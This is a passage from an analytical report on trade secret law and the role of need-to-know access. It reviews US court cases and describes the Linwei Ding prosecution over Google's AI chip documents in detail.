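The opinion doesn't say how many Boeing employees could have read the papers, and the court didn't list any limit on that number among Boeing's precautions. Prosecutors still met the criminal standard of proof. But the appeals judges asked only whether a rational judge could have found the precautions reasonable, viewing the evidence in the prosecution's favour. They didn't have to decide whether Boeing had protected its papers well, and the binders under Chung's house suggest it hadn't.

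Boeing did restrict access to a database of shuttle drawings. Chung downloaded more than 500 specifications from it shortly before a trip to China in 2002. He used correction fluid to hide the user name, the date or other details on more than a third of them, and on one he covered a warning that the contents were proprietary. Prosecutors used these downloads as evidence of what he was doing but didn't claim that the specifications were trade secrets. Neither the access restriction nor the warning label stopped Chung, who was an authorised user, though his effort to hide the label suggests that he understood it.

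Boeing's rules were also looser in practice. Chung's former supervisor testified that engineers sometimes took work home to finish it and brought it back within days. In an earlier case, *Buffets v. Klinke* (1996), the Ninth Circuit had ruled against an owner whose employees could take job manuals home and had never been told that the manuals were secret or how to protect them. Boeing had given its staff that information, and several engineers testified that they could never keep documents at home permanently.

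The number of elements in Boeing's antenna remained a trade secret even after its engineers presented material similar to the slides at a conference that competitors attended. The engineers had left out that number, from which a rival could have learned that the antenna could work without an active cooling system. An AI researcher who describes a training method in public could similarly keep the exact settings secret, if they know which details to leave out.

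A sale to one competitor doesn't necessarily end protection either. In a 2017 appeal, *United States v. Liew*, the defendants argued that DuPont had failed to guard its technology because it had sold a plant that used the technology. The Ninth Circuit rejected the argument, according to Seyfarth's *Trade Secrets May Retain Protections Despite Disclosure to Single Competitor* (2017). The judges found no clear authority on whether telling a single competitor makes information generally known, so a company that sells equipment without binding the buyer to secrecy still takes a risk.

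### A short access list and a salesman's laptop

Yellowfin Yachts, a maker of fishing boats, kept its customer records behind usernames and passwords, and fewer than 5% of its employees had access. Yellowfin lost despite this need-to-know limit, a kind of protection that the court in *Chung* never mentioned.

Kevin Barker, Yellowfin's vice president of sales, was among the people with access. When Yellowfin hired him in 2006, he refused to sign an employment agreement with confidentiality clauses. The company then encouraged him to keep customer information on his own laptop and phone. On his last day in 2014, he downloaded hundreds of files from the company's main server, including customers' purchasing histories and the specifications they had ordered. He went on to found a rival boat builder.

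In 2018 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, applied the state's version of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act and upheld a ruling that ended Yellowfin's claim before trial. The judges accepted that passwords and restricted access were useful steps, but thought Yellowfin had undone them by sending the records to devices it didn't control. Yellowfin hadn't marked the records as confidential, told Barker how to secure them, or asked him to return or delete anything when he left. The founder said he had warned employees that the information must never go to outside companies. The court didn't think a reasonable jury could find that warning enough, even combined with an unspoken understanding with a man who had refused to sign.

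Yellowfin made so many mistakes that the ruling doesn't show which of them would have defeated its claim alone. A signed agreement might have saved the claim even with the files on Barker's phone. The same court had already found spoken warnings insufficient in *Warehouse Solutions v. Integrated Logistics*, an unpublished 2015 decision. It also treated the lack of a written agreement in that case as relevant to whether the owner had done enough, as ArentFox Schiff's *Eleventh Circuit* explains.

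The access list kept the records from more than 95% of Yellowfin's staff, but Barker needed them for his job. An AI company could face a similar argument if it limits a training recipe to 50 researchers and then lets them keep their notes on personal laptops. It would be in a stronger position than Yellowfin if all 50 had signed agreements and it collected or wiped their copies when they left.

### Partners who owe no duty

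Suppliers and customers often need to see a secret too, and a company's own access rules don't bind them. Turret Labs had this problem with Dock EnRoll, its software for paying fees and scheduling shipments in air cargo. It kept the servers in monitored cages inside a data centre with restricted entry. Users needed a login, and Lufthansa's American cargo business, which had an exclusive licence, decided who got one. According to Turret Labs, its competitor CargoSprint got access by posing to Lufthansa as a freight forwarder, a company that arranges shipping for others, then worked out how the software functioned and built its own version.

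In *Turret Labs v. CargoSprint* (2022), the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of Turret Labs's suit, which had been thrown out before either side presented evidence. Turret Labs had not alleged that Lufthansa, or anyone else who used the software, had promised to keep it confidential. Any user could watch how the program behaved and imitate it, so the judges called the caged servers "largely irrelevant". Turret Labs also hinted that CargoSprint had hacked into the software's inner workings, but didn't explain how its security might have prevented that.

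The court's reasoning depends on what the secret is. If all users can see how a program works, judges will look mainly at who gets access and what those people have agreed to. The analysis is different for a secret that users can't see. The Second Circuit cited *InteliClear v. ETC* (2020), in which the Ninth Circuit found that a software company had taken reasonable measures by encrypting its source code and requiring its licensees to agree to confidentiality. The *Turret Labs* decision is a summary order, so it doesn't bind later courts, but a chip company that lets a supplier use an internal design tool would still be unwise to rely on passwords alone.

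Even a signed confidentiality agreement may not be enough. In May 2011, nClosures, which designed metal cases for tablet computers, signed one with the manufacturer Block and Company and then shared its design files. By March 2012, Block had developed a competing case. In *nClosures Inc. v. Block & Co., Inc.* (2014), the Seventh Circuit held that nClosures couldn't enforce the agreement.

The appeal was about breach of contract, not trade secrets, but Illinois courts apply a similar test. They enforce a confidentiality agreement only if the information is confidential and the owner made reasonable efforts to keep it that way. nClosures hadn't marked its drawings confidential, locked them up or stored them on a computer with limited access. It hadn't asked individual Block employees to sign anything, and it hadn't required agreements from the outside designer who drew the case or the firms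 that manufactured earlier versions.

One of nClosures' founders stated under oath that the company shared designs only under non-disclosure agreements and gave employees access only on a need-to-know basis. The missing agreements contradicted the first claim. The court didn't discuss the second separately, but it found no evidence that the designs were stored in a way that would have enforced such a rule. A written need-to-know policy is poor evidence of protection when nothing in the company's files or contracts shows that anyone applied it.

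The result seems harsh on nClosures, because Block had promised in writing to use the designs only to evaluate and pursue business between the two companies. If the purpose of precautions is to give notice, as Varadarajan argues, Block had notice. The judges relied instead on *Tax Track v. New Investor World* (2007), in which an owner had sent a company memo to between 600 and 700 people without stamping it confidential, and only some recipients had signed agreements. The court counted the number of recipients against the owner, along with the missing stamp and signatures, but set no maximum.

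### BladeRoom's two-year agreement

BladeRoom builds data centres from large factory-made sections. In August 2011 it began talks about selling itself to a competitor, Emerson Electric, and both signed a confidentiality agreement that BladeRoom had drafted. The following year BladeRoom showed an Emerson team its design documents, a factory and a working data centre in the United Kingdom. Facebook, a potential customer, sent a team in the same week. BladeRoom tried to keep the two teams apart, but they had already arranged to meet. Facebook later hired Emerson to design and build a data centre in northern Sweden.

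BladeRoom sued Facebook and Emerson, and Facebook settled halfway through the 2018 trial. The jury found that Emerson had broken the agreement and misappropriated trade secrets, and awarded BladeRoom $30 million. The judge added $30 million in punitive damages and roughly $18 million in fees.

BladeRoom's precautions were fairly thorough. *BladeRoom Group Limited et al v. Facebook, Inc* (Northern District of California, 2018), which upheld the verdict, describes agreements with employees, clients, suppliers and distributors, along with passwords, confidentiality markings and restricted access to the premises. BladeRoom also avoided keeping all its confidential information in one place, a simple form of compartmentalisation. Its chief executive and a director testified about these measures. Emerson argued that BladeRoom needed expert witnesses to prove it had trade secrets, but the judge disagreed.

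The Ninth Circuit overturned the verdict in *BladeRoom Group Ltd. v. Emerson Electric Co* (2021) because of one clause in the agreement. The clause said that the duties were continuing and would outlast the negotiations, "provided that this agreement shall terminate" two years after its date. The trial judge had thought it absurd for a contract meant to protect secrets to stop protecting them after two years, and barred Emerson from arguing that it did. The Ninth Circuit applied English law, as the contract required, read the clause literally, and held that Emerson's duties had ended in August 2013.

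That made the timing crucial. Facebook had verbally approved Emerson's design in October 2012, when the design was about 10% complete, but the two companies didn't sign a contract until March 2014. Emerson could have misused the secrets before August 2013, while it was still bound, or afterwards, and the jury hadn't said which. Under California law, an owner that discloses a secret to someone with no duty to protect it has no misappropriation claim against that person. The appeals court therefore threw out the findings on both contract and trade secrets and ordered a new trial. According to the Northern District of California's *BladeRoom Group Limited v. Emerson Electric Co* (2022), the parties told the court in December 2022 that they had settled, and the judge cancelled the trial date.

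The appeals judges found no fault with BladeRoom's passwords, labels or storage. These could do little once BladeRoom had chosen to show Emerson the designs, because BladeRoom then depended on Emerson's promise to keep them secret. Chip and data-centre designs can remain valuable for longer than two years, so an owner needs a longer promise or one that lasts as long as the information stays secret.

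### Google's designs and a supplier's creditor

A secret can also reach someone who never negotiated with its owner. From 2016, Google worked with CNEX Labs, a chip company, on hardware for Google's servers and gave it technical information for the project. CNEX stopped operating in April 2024. Its lender, Point Financial, then claimed all of CNEX's assets under an unpaid loan. Point told Google's manufacturers to stop using CNEX's technology for Google's orders and said it planned to sell the assets. Google sued in May 2025 because it feared that a competitor would buy them.

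In the Northern District of California's *Google LLC v. Point Financial, Inc.* (2025), Judge Beth Labson Freeman temporarily barred Point, a lender, from selling or disclosing the disputed technology. She found that Google would probably prove it had trade secrets. Her only example of Google's precautions was that it required confidentiality agreements before sharing the information. She didn't examine how many people at Google or CNEX had access. Point could not gain greater rights over the technology than CNEX had held, so Google's contract with CNEX limited what Point could do with it.

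The ruling relied on statements from Google's side and came less than two weeks after Google filed suit, so it is weaker evidence about the legal standard than a verdict would be. Freeman said she might narrow the order if someone could separate CNEX's own technology from Google's. Point wanted Google to post $150 million in case the order proved wrong, but Freeman set the sum at $250,000.

The dispute has since reached the Ninth Circuit. At the April 2026 hearing, the judges seemed unsure whether to bar Point from interfering with production, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Torn Over Google's Ban Against Lender in Chip Case* (2026). Point was demanding $17 million in royalties, while Google said its licence became royalty-free when CNEX closed. The court left an injunction in place in May, according to Weld's *9th Circ. Upholds Chip Injunction In Google Contract Case* (2026),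 but the case continues.

Google's internal access lists could not have prevented this problem, because the information was already at CNEX. Besides a confidentiality agreement, a company in Google's position can reduce the risk by having the supplier keep the customer's designs in separate files, so that a creditor can take the supplier's property without also taking the customer's secrets.

### Photographs from an aeroplane

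*E.I. duPont v. Christopher* (1970), a Texas case, is the standard example of a thief getting past sensible precautions by unusual means. Photographers took pictures of a DuPont plant from the air for a client they refused to name. They argued that they had flown where anyone may fly and owed DuPont no duty of confidence.

The Fifth Circuit held that DuPont could sue anyway, because taking the photographs could be an improper way to learn a secret even if the flight itself was lawful. DuPont had little reason to expect this kind of spying, so the lack of a temporary roof didn't count against it. The court still expected owners to take ordinary precautions, so the ruling offers little protection to a company that leaves designs in plain view of passers-by.

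What counts as unexpected changes over time. Small drones have made aerial photographs cheap, so a company building a secret data centre today might have to consider the risk of aerial photography. The decision gives employers only limited help in insider theft cases. Uploading files to a private account is a familiar way to steal them, so an employer that has never thought about it can hardly call it unexpected. An employer would be closer to DuPont's position if insiders had carried out a long conspiracy to defeat several working controls.

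### What litigation statistics leave out

Individual cases can't show how often owners lose because of poor precautions. Winston & Strawn put the figure at 11% for disputed cases filed from 2009 to 2018, but it is hard for a company to use that figure to decide how much to spend on security, partly because it omits disputes that end privately. Facebook settled with BladeRoom before the jury decided the claims against it, and Emerson settled before a second jury could decide whether it had misused the designs within the relevant period.

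Settlements can distort the figure in either direction. An owner with weak precautions may accept a small payment to avoid a ruling, so losses in court can understate how common weak precautions are. A defendant facing an owner with excellent records may also settle, so weak claims make up a larger share of the cases judges decide. The invented numbers below show two very different sets of 1,000 disputes that would both produce a figure of about 11%. For simplicity, owners with weak precautions always lose on this point if they reach a ruling, and other owners never do.

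| | Weak precautions are common | Weak precautions are rare |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes in which the owner's precautions were weak | 300 | 40 |
| Number of these that reach a ruling | 30 (1 in 10) | 20 (1 in 2) |
| Disputes in which the owner's precautions were sound | 700 | 960 |
| Number of these that reach a ruling | About 233 (1 in 3) | 160 (1 in 6) |
| Share of rulings that the owner loses on precautions | About 11% | About 11% |

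In one set, 30% of owners had protected their secrets badly, and in the other only 4% had. A reader can't distinguish the two sets by the percentage of losses without information about the settlements.

Courts decide many trade secret cases on issues other than the owner's precautions, so counting wins and losses in those cases is a poor way to judge whether the precautions were adequate. WilmerHale's *Readily Ascertainable* (2026), a review of rulings from March and April, includes a Massachusetts case that Amyndas Pharmaceuticals lost because it couldn't show that Alexion had used its alleged secrets. In Texas, an appeals court threw out HouseCanary's $706 million verdict against Amrock because the jury instructions included ways of taking the secrets that the evidence didn't support. A jury awarded HouseCanary $175 million in the retrial.

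Early orders are also hard to count. In *Juries.AI, Inc. v. Vincent Sheu* (2025), a suit filed in November 2025, the Northern District of California granted a company a temporary restraining order against its former co-founder. Such an order rests on a prediction about who will win, and it may be the only ruling in the case if the sides settle.

It is also hard to tell statistically which precautions help most. Careful companies tend to adopt several at once, as BladeRoom did with its contracts, passwords and labels. If such companies win more often, any one of their precautions could appear to be the reason. A researcher would need many cases in which owners took some precautions but not others, and would have to rely on judges to mention the precautions that made no difference.

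### Need-to-know as one factor

None of the rulings here requires need-to-know access for trade secret protection. The official comment to the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, which the Ninth Circuit quoted in *Chung*, lists it among the measures courts have accepted, along with telling employees that a trade secret exists and controlling entry to a plant. These are examples, so an owner can leave one out if its other precautions are good enough.

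| Case | Limits on who could see the secret | Confidentiality agreement | Markings | Result for the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Chung* | None counted by the court | Signed by employees, including Chung | On two of four documents | Precautions held sufficient |
| Yellowfin | Fewer than 5% of employees | Barker refused to sign | None | Lost before trial |
| *Tax Track* | Sent to 600–700 people | Signed by some recipients | None | Lost before trial |
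| nClosures | Need-to-know policy, but no restricted storage | Signed by Block, but not by the designer or earlier manufacturers | None | Lost before trial |
| Turret Labs | Logins approved by Lufthansa | None alleged | Not discussed | Suit dismissed |
| BladeRoom | Restricted premises and separate storage | Signed, but ended after two years | Yes | Won at trial, lost the verdict on appeal, then settled |
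| Google v. Point Financial | Not discussed | Signed before Google shared the information | Not discussed | Won a temporary order |

The results in these cases match the presence of confidentiality agreements more closely than limits on access. Yellowfin had the clearest limit on access and lost, while prosecutors in *Chung* succeeded without showing any limit on who could read the four antenna documents. Boeing and Google both had agreements, and Turret Labs lost largely because it could point to none. The exception is nClosures, which had an agreement but lost after taking almost no other precautions.

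The comparison is limited because the cases arose under different laws and reached judges at different stages. *Chung* shows only that a fact-finder could accept Boeing's precautions, whereas the judges in the Yellowfin case thought no reasonable jury could accept the boat builder's. Seven disputes with unusual facts can't establish how much weight a typical court gives each measure.

Need-to-know limits can still make the difference in a close case. In *Chung*, the Ninth Circuit cited *Wyeth v. Natural Biologics*, a 2005 decision in which limited access supported the owner's claim, along with training, document control and confidentiality agreements. Wide access could also hurt an owner under Posner's comparison of costs and benefits. If a secret is worth billions and a company could cheaply remove access for thousands of people who never use it, letting them keep that access is harder to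 defend. Linwei Ding's lawyers had an opportunity to make this argument, because they said Google had widely shared many of the documents he took.

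## United States v. Ding: the test applied to Google's AI chip documents

On 29 January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding of stealing Google's secrets about AI chips and the supercomputers that use them. His lawyers had argued that Google shared many of the documents too widely for them to qualify as trade secrets. The jury found enough secrets to convict him on every count, but by the defence's tally it found most of the alleged secrets unproven.

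### Ding's job and his companies in China

Google hired Ding as a software engineer in 2019. He signed an employment agreement that February and the company's code of conduct the day after he started work in May. His work on software for graphics processors (GPUs) gave him authorised access to confidential material about Google's data centres.

In its 2025 indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that Ding uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account at intervals from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. About three weeks after the first upload, he began receiving emails from the chief executive of Rongshu, a young Beijing company that planned to make software to speed up machine learning on GPUs. The emails indicated that Rongshu had offered to make him chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares. Ding went to China that October for almost five months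 and joined meetings there to raise money for Rongshu, but he never told Google about the company.

By the end of May 2023 Ding had founded a second company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and was acting as its chief executive, again without Google's knowledge. Zhisuan proposed to build a cluster management system that would speed up the training of large AI models. A start-up programme called MiraclePlus accepted the company, and a MiraclePlus affiliate invested in return for 7% of it. On 24 November 2023 Ding pitched Zhisuan to investors at a MiraclePlus conference in Beijing. Five days later he circulated a company document that cited experience with Google's platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

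Prosecutors told the jury that the timing of Ding's uploads matched his business plans. He took roughly 50 of the documents at issue while he was joining Rongshu and a second batch around the time he founded Zhisuan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). The article also reports that prosecutor Molly Priedeman said in closing arguments that Ding uploaded more files when potential investors asked for technical details.

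### Seven categories of secrets

The indictment listed seven categories of alleged secrets, which together covered most of what Google needs to build an AI supercomputer. Three concerned Google's TPUs: the specifications of the chip's main components, the design and performance of whole TPU systems, and the software that runs them. Two covered the machines Google builds around purchased GPUs and the software that makes those machines work together. The last two covered a Google-designed component of the SmartNIC, a network card that takes over networking work from a server's main processor, and the card's software.

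Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Google hoped some of the chip designs would give it an edge over Amazon and Microsoft, which design their own chips, and make it less dependent on Nvidia.

### How Google found out

Google's automated monitoring missed the copying for months. It did detect a separate upload on 2 December 2023, when Ding sent more files to a second personal account while he was in China. He told a Google investigator on 8 December that he wanted the files as evidence of his work and had no intention of leaving Google. He then signed an affidavit stating that he had permanently deleted every copy of Google's non-public information in his possession. He didn't mention the more than 1,000 files he had uploaded earlier.

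Six days later Ding booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January, and he resigned on 26 December. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning, which puts the download after the affidavit.

Around 29 December, Google learned that Ding had appeared at the Beijing conference as Zhisuan's chief executive. It suspended his network access, locked his laptop remotely and searched his network activity history, where it found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Investigators also checked camera footage from the entrance to his building, which showed another employee scanning Ding's badge on three days that December when he was in China. Prosecutors said the employee was a former intern of Ding's and had scanned the badge at his request. Google's security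 staff collected Ding's laptop and phone on 4 January 2024, and the FBI searched his home two days later.

More than 19 months had passed since the first upload. The decisive clue was a public talk, although Google's logs had recorded the uploads all along.

### Google's precautions

Prosecutors had to show that Google took reasonable measures to protect its secrets, so the indictment describes many of the company's security measures. The table compares them with what happened in Ding's case.

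| Google's measure | What happened with Ding |
|---|---|
| Guards, cameras and badge-controlled entrances, with some floors open only to certain staff | A colleague scanned his badge while he was in China, and the cameras later exposed this |
| Software that monitored and logged certain data transfers | The logs let Google trace the earlier uploads after it became suspicious |
| Identity checks on every device, and two-factor login | These posed no obstacle, since Ding had a company laptop and a valid account |
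| Alerts when a login and a badge scan came from different places | The indictment doesn't mention one |
| Automatic limits on network access from China, North Korea and Iran | He still managed to upload files from China in December 2023 |
| An employment agreement and a code of conduct | He signed both in 2019 |
| Security training for new staff, repeated periodically | All employees had to complete it, including modules on trade secrets |
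| Access limited to staff with related duties | The two sides disagreed about whether this limit existed |

In his contract, Ding had promised to hold Google's confidential information in strict confidence, to use it only for Google's benefit, to keep no copies after he left, and not to take outside work that competed with Google's business. A new employee who read the agreement would have known that it forbade uploading chip documents to a private account for another company's benefit, however the documents were labeled.

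Most of the measures were better at keeping outsiders away or helping investigators afterwards than at stopping an employee with a valid login. The location alert could have been an exception, because it was built to detect mismatches such as a badge scan in California and a login from China. A colleague scanned Ding's badge in California while Ding was in China, but the indictment doesn't say whether Ding used the network on the days of the scans.

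### The openness defence

The indictment claims that Google restricted all seven categories to "a subset of employees whose job duties related to the subject matter". But the defence told the jury that over 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

| | The indictment | The defence |
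|---|---|---|
| Who could open the documents | Staff whose duties related to the subject | Over 160,000 employees and contractors, for many of the documents |
| Confidentiality labels | Not mentioned | Missing from some documents and wrongly applied to others |
| Public information | The documents contained trade secrets | Google's patents had already disclosed some of the content |
| What employees knew | Contracts, a code of conduct and training told them to keep secrets | Breaking a workplace rule doesn't make someone a criminal |

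The word "many" allows for some documents having had shorter access lists, so each side may have been right about part of the collection. But the indictment's claim covers all seven categories, and it can't be right about a document that nearly the whole company could open. Neither statement is evidence, because the indictment's claim is an allegation that prosecutors had to prove and the other is a lawyer's argument about what the trial had shown.

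The inclusion of contractors may matter more legally than the number of people with access. According to the indictment, every employee had to sign the employment agreement, so even a document open to all employees would have reached only people who owed Google a duty of confidence. The indictment includes nothing about what contractors signed. As the Turret Labs case shows, access by people who have not promised confidentiality can defeat a trade secret claim.

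Ding's lawyer Grant Fondo told the jury that "no one seemed to know what the system was" for labelling documents. Some of the 105 documents at issue had no confidentiality notice, and his colleague Lora Krsulich pointed to a picture of a cartoon that did. Posner had refused to penalise Rockwell for marking too much as confidential, but labels used this loosely give employees little notice of what is secret.

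The patents raised a separate problem, because information that Google had published couldn't be secret, however well it guarded its own documents. But patents don't necessarily disclose everything an engineer needs to build a system. Prosecutors' experts testified that Ding's documents would let him skip large parts of a design process that had taken Google over ten years.

Krsulich also argued that the documents had no value by themselves. She compared taking them to removing one piece from a complex puzzle, and said the value came from the billions Google had spent on infrastructure. A start-up couldn't match that spending by reading documents, but the legal test is whether secrecy gives information value, and a rival with money for hardware would still gain from knowing which designs worked. The puzzle comparison is also poor, because Ding had taken documents about the chips, the machines,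 the network cards and the software that joined them.

Fondo's remaining argument was that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. Even if true, this wasn't a complete defence. The theft counts required proof that he took, copied or possessed the secrets without permission, intending to benefit someone other than Google and knowing that Google would be harmed, but they didn't require proof that anyone had built anything with them.

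### From 14 convictions to seven

The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) charged Ding with four counts of theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors later expanded the case to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secrets. After an 11-day trial, the jury deliberated for three hours and found Ding guilty on all 14 counts.

The verdict was less favourable to Google than it might seem from the number of convictions. Jurors had to mark which of the alleged secrets Ding had stolen. According to the defence's request for an acquittal or new trial, quoted in MLex's *Former Google AI engineer Ding seeks new trial* (2026), they found that the government had failed to prove its case on 97 of the 112.

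In June, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected both of Ding's bids for a new trial. In the first, Ding claimed that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reports that Chhabria upheld the theft convictions on 29 June, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the secrets.

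The espionage counts also required proof that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent acting for one. Before the trial, Chhabria ruled that the foreign government didn't need to have sponsored or coordinated the theft, Courthouse News reported. Prosecutors could therefore rely on Ding's own plans. He had cited Chinese national policy in presentations to investors. He had also prepared an application to a state-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China reach an international level of computing power. An internal Zhisuan memo named government agencies and universities as possible customers.

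Ding had finished the uploads by the spring of 2023, but the evidence about the government came from that autumn and winter. Chhabria thought it a "real stretch" to infer Ding's intent during the uploads from his later conduct, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

Prosecutors also pointed to the December 2023 download, which came after Ding's dealings with state bodies. But the judge doubted that moving files Ding had already stolen to another device was a new theft, as Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies* reports. The judge also said prosecutors hadn't presented it to the jury as one.

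On 20 August he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), the evidence did not indicate that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, and suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

Law360 reported that the same ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". That helped Ding on the espionage charges, but it reflects badly on Google's security, because a disorganised engineer had removed more than 1,000 confidential files and gone unnoticed for over a year. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* also observes that the ruling doesn't exonerate Google's security.

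Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reported nearly $190,000 in restitution and a fine of $2,500. Business Today (2026) gives the same prison term but puts the fine at $25,000.

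Both sides are appealing. The Justice Department wants to restore the espionage convictions, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is challenging his theft conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

On 19 October the US State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four entities connected with MiraclePlus. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) doesn't list Rongshu among the five. For three of them, all investment partnerships, the Office of Foreign Assets Control's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) blocks their property and prohibits transactions with them, except for importing goods. It also bars Americans from buying significant amounts of their shares or debt.

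The State Department said that Zhisuan had knowingly taken part in or benefited from significant theft on or after 5 January 2023, so its stated reason doesn't cover Ding's 2022 uploads. This was a government decision, not a court finding that Zhisuan had used Google's designs. China's commerce ministry expressed "firm opposition" and promised unspecified measures in response.

### Reconciling the counts of files and pages

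Accounts of the case give very different totals for what Ding took, mostly because they count different things.

| Number | What it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 | Files with confidential information in his first personal account | The 2025 indictment |
| 1,255 | Documents transferred in 2022 and 2023 | Prosecutors, as reported from the 2026 hearings |
| About 14,000 | Pages in those 1,255 documents | Prosecutors, as reported from the same hearings |
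| More than 2,000 | Pages of confidential information containing trade secrets | The Justice Department's announcement of the verdict |
| 105 | Documents that prosecutors said contained trade secrets | The trial |
| 112 | Alleged trade secrets on which the jury decided | The defence's motion |
| 15 | Alleged secrets left after subtracting the 97 not proven | The defence's motion |

The first two figures are compatible, since 1,255 is more than 1,000. Bloomberg Government's report on the opening statements said Ding had transferred over 14,000 files, but "files" is probably a mistake for "pages". At 14,000 pages, the 1,255 documents would average about 11 pages each. The Justice Department's 2,000 pages may refer to the 105 documents alone, which would average around 20 pages each.

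Prosecutors therefore claimed trade secrets in only about one in 12 of the documents. The rest could still have been confidential under Ding's contract. Prosecutors would have had to prove each additional secret beyond reasonable doubt, which gave them a reason to be selective, as they had been with Chung's 300,000 pages.

The figure of 112 alleged secrets is harder to explain, but it equals 105 documents plus seven categories, so the jury may have decided on each category as well as each document. If so, and if it accepted all seven categories, it found only eight individual documents to be trade secrets. If the categories weren't counted separately, it found as many as 15.

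### What the verdict proves about reasonable measures

The jury must have rejected the defence's broadest claim, that none of the documents qualified as trade secrets. Jurors could find a trade secret proven only if it met every part of the legal definition, including reasonable measures, beyond reasonable doubt. They found that at least some of the material met this standard, even after hearing that much of the company could open many of the documents.

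The verdict doesn't establish that a document open to 160,000 people can be a trade secret. Jurors give no reasons, so the 15 proven secrets could be ones that few people could open, or widely available documents that Google had labelled properly. The defence's total doesn't show which.

Google's guards, contracts and training covered all the documents alike, so they can't explain why jurors accepted some alleged secrets and not others. The difference probably lay in the documents themselves or in the evidence about each one. The defence had offered several reasons for rejecting a document, with very different implications for need-to-know access.

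| Possible reason for rejecting a document | What it would imply about access |
|---|---|
| Too many people could open it | Wide access can cost an owner its trade secret |
| It had no confidentiality notice | Clear labels mattered, whatever the number of readers |
| A patent had already disclosed the content | Nothing, since no precaution could have kept it secret |
| Secrecy gave it no economic value | Nothing |
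| Jurors had doubts or disagreed about the evidence | Nothing definite |

Disagreement among jurors could explain many of the 97 omitted items. Federal verdicts must be unanimous, so one doubtful juror may have been enough to keep an item off the list. The jury also took only three hours, or about a minute and a half for each of the 112 alleged secrets, even if it spent no time on intent. Jurors may have looked for the clearest examples in each category and stopped when they had enough to convict. If so, the 97 omissions show very little about Google's precautions.

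The criminal standard of proof makes the failures still harder to interpret, because some of the 97 might have passed under the lower standard used in civil suits. A jury's verdict also doesn't bind later courts, though a decision on Ding's appeal could. In *Chung*, the Ninth Circuit has already accepted precautions that set no maximum number of readers.

### Would stricter need-to-know access have stopped Ding?

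Google's rule, as the indictment describes it, is looser than strict need-to-know. A GPU engineer's duties "relate" to TPUs in a general way, because both chips run AI models in the same data centres. Under a strict rule, he could see a particular TPU specification only if his current task required it. The table applies that test to the seven categories. It is a rough judgement based on Ding's job description, and a better one would require knowing his actual assignments.

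| Category | Connection with his GPU work | Access under a strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications of TPU components | None obvious | Probably none |
| Design and performance of TPU systems | None obvious | Probably none |
| TPU software | Similar problems on different hardware | None without a specific assignment |
| GPU machines and systems | His software had to run on them | At least part |
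| GPU communication and allocation software | Close to his own work | Most of it |
| SmartNIC chip component | Weak | Probably none |
| SmartNIC software | Useful where GPU work depended on the network | Perhaps a summary or part |

Under this division, Ding would have lost access to most of Google's chip designs. He could still have requested them, but a manager would have had an obvious reason to ask why a GPU programmer needed the internal specifications of a TPU. A refusal would have kept the designs secret, and repeated requests might have drawn attention to him much earlier than a conference in Beijing did.

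Ding would still have had the GPU material, which was closest to what his companies planned to sell. Rongshu was working on software to accelerate machine learning on GPUs, and Zhisuan wanted to manage large clusters of chips. The TPU specifications would have been less immediately useful to a start-up that wasn't yet designing chips. They could have become more useful later, since the Justice Department said trial evidence showed he also intended to work on custom machine-learning chips with a state-controlled organisation.

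Removing access from thousands of uninvolved employees would have reduced the risk from them, as in the exposure model, but Ding would have kept his access to GPU software. To protect that material, Google needed to notice the copying and respond quickly. By 8 December 2023, it knew that he had sent files to a private account, but the indictment describes no search of his network history until three weeks later. An earlier search could have uncovered the first uploads before Ding downloaded the secrets to his own computer.

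## Other thefts from chip makers and AI laboratories

Linwei Ding opened Google's files with his own login and uploaded them. In other cases, people allegedly got secrets by recording meetings, making handwritten notes or asking former coworkers for help. The benefit of stricter need-to-know limits would have depended largely on whether each person needed the information for work.

Taiwan's courts have concluded one of the TSMC cases. Most of the other accounts come from criminal charges or civil complaints, which present one side's claims before a court has tested them.

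### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national, joined OpenAI in July 2025 and worked as an engineer on its product team, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. On 30 September 2026, staff found a hidden recorder in an executive conference room. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) alleges that Alfozan hid it there, and gives OpenAI's estimate that it had been there since about 28 September. He had no authority to enter the room or attend meetings there, but cameras had filmed him near it on several dates.

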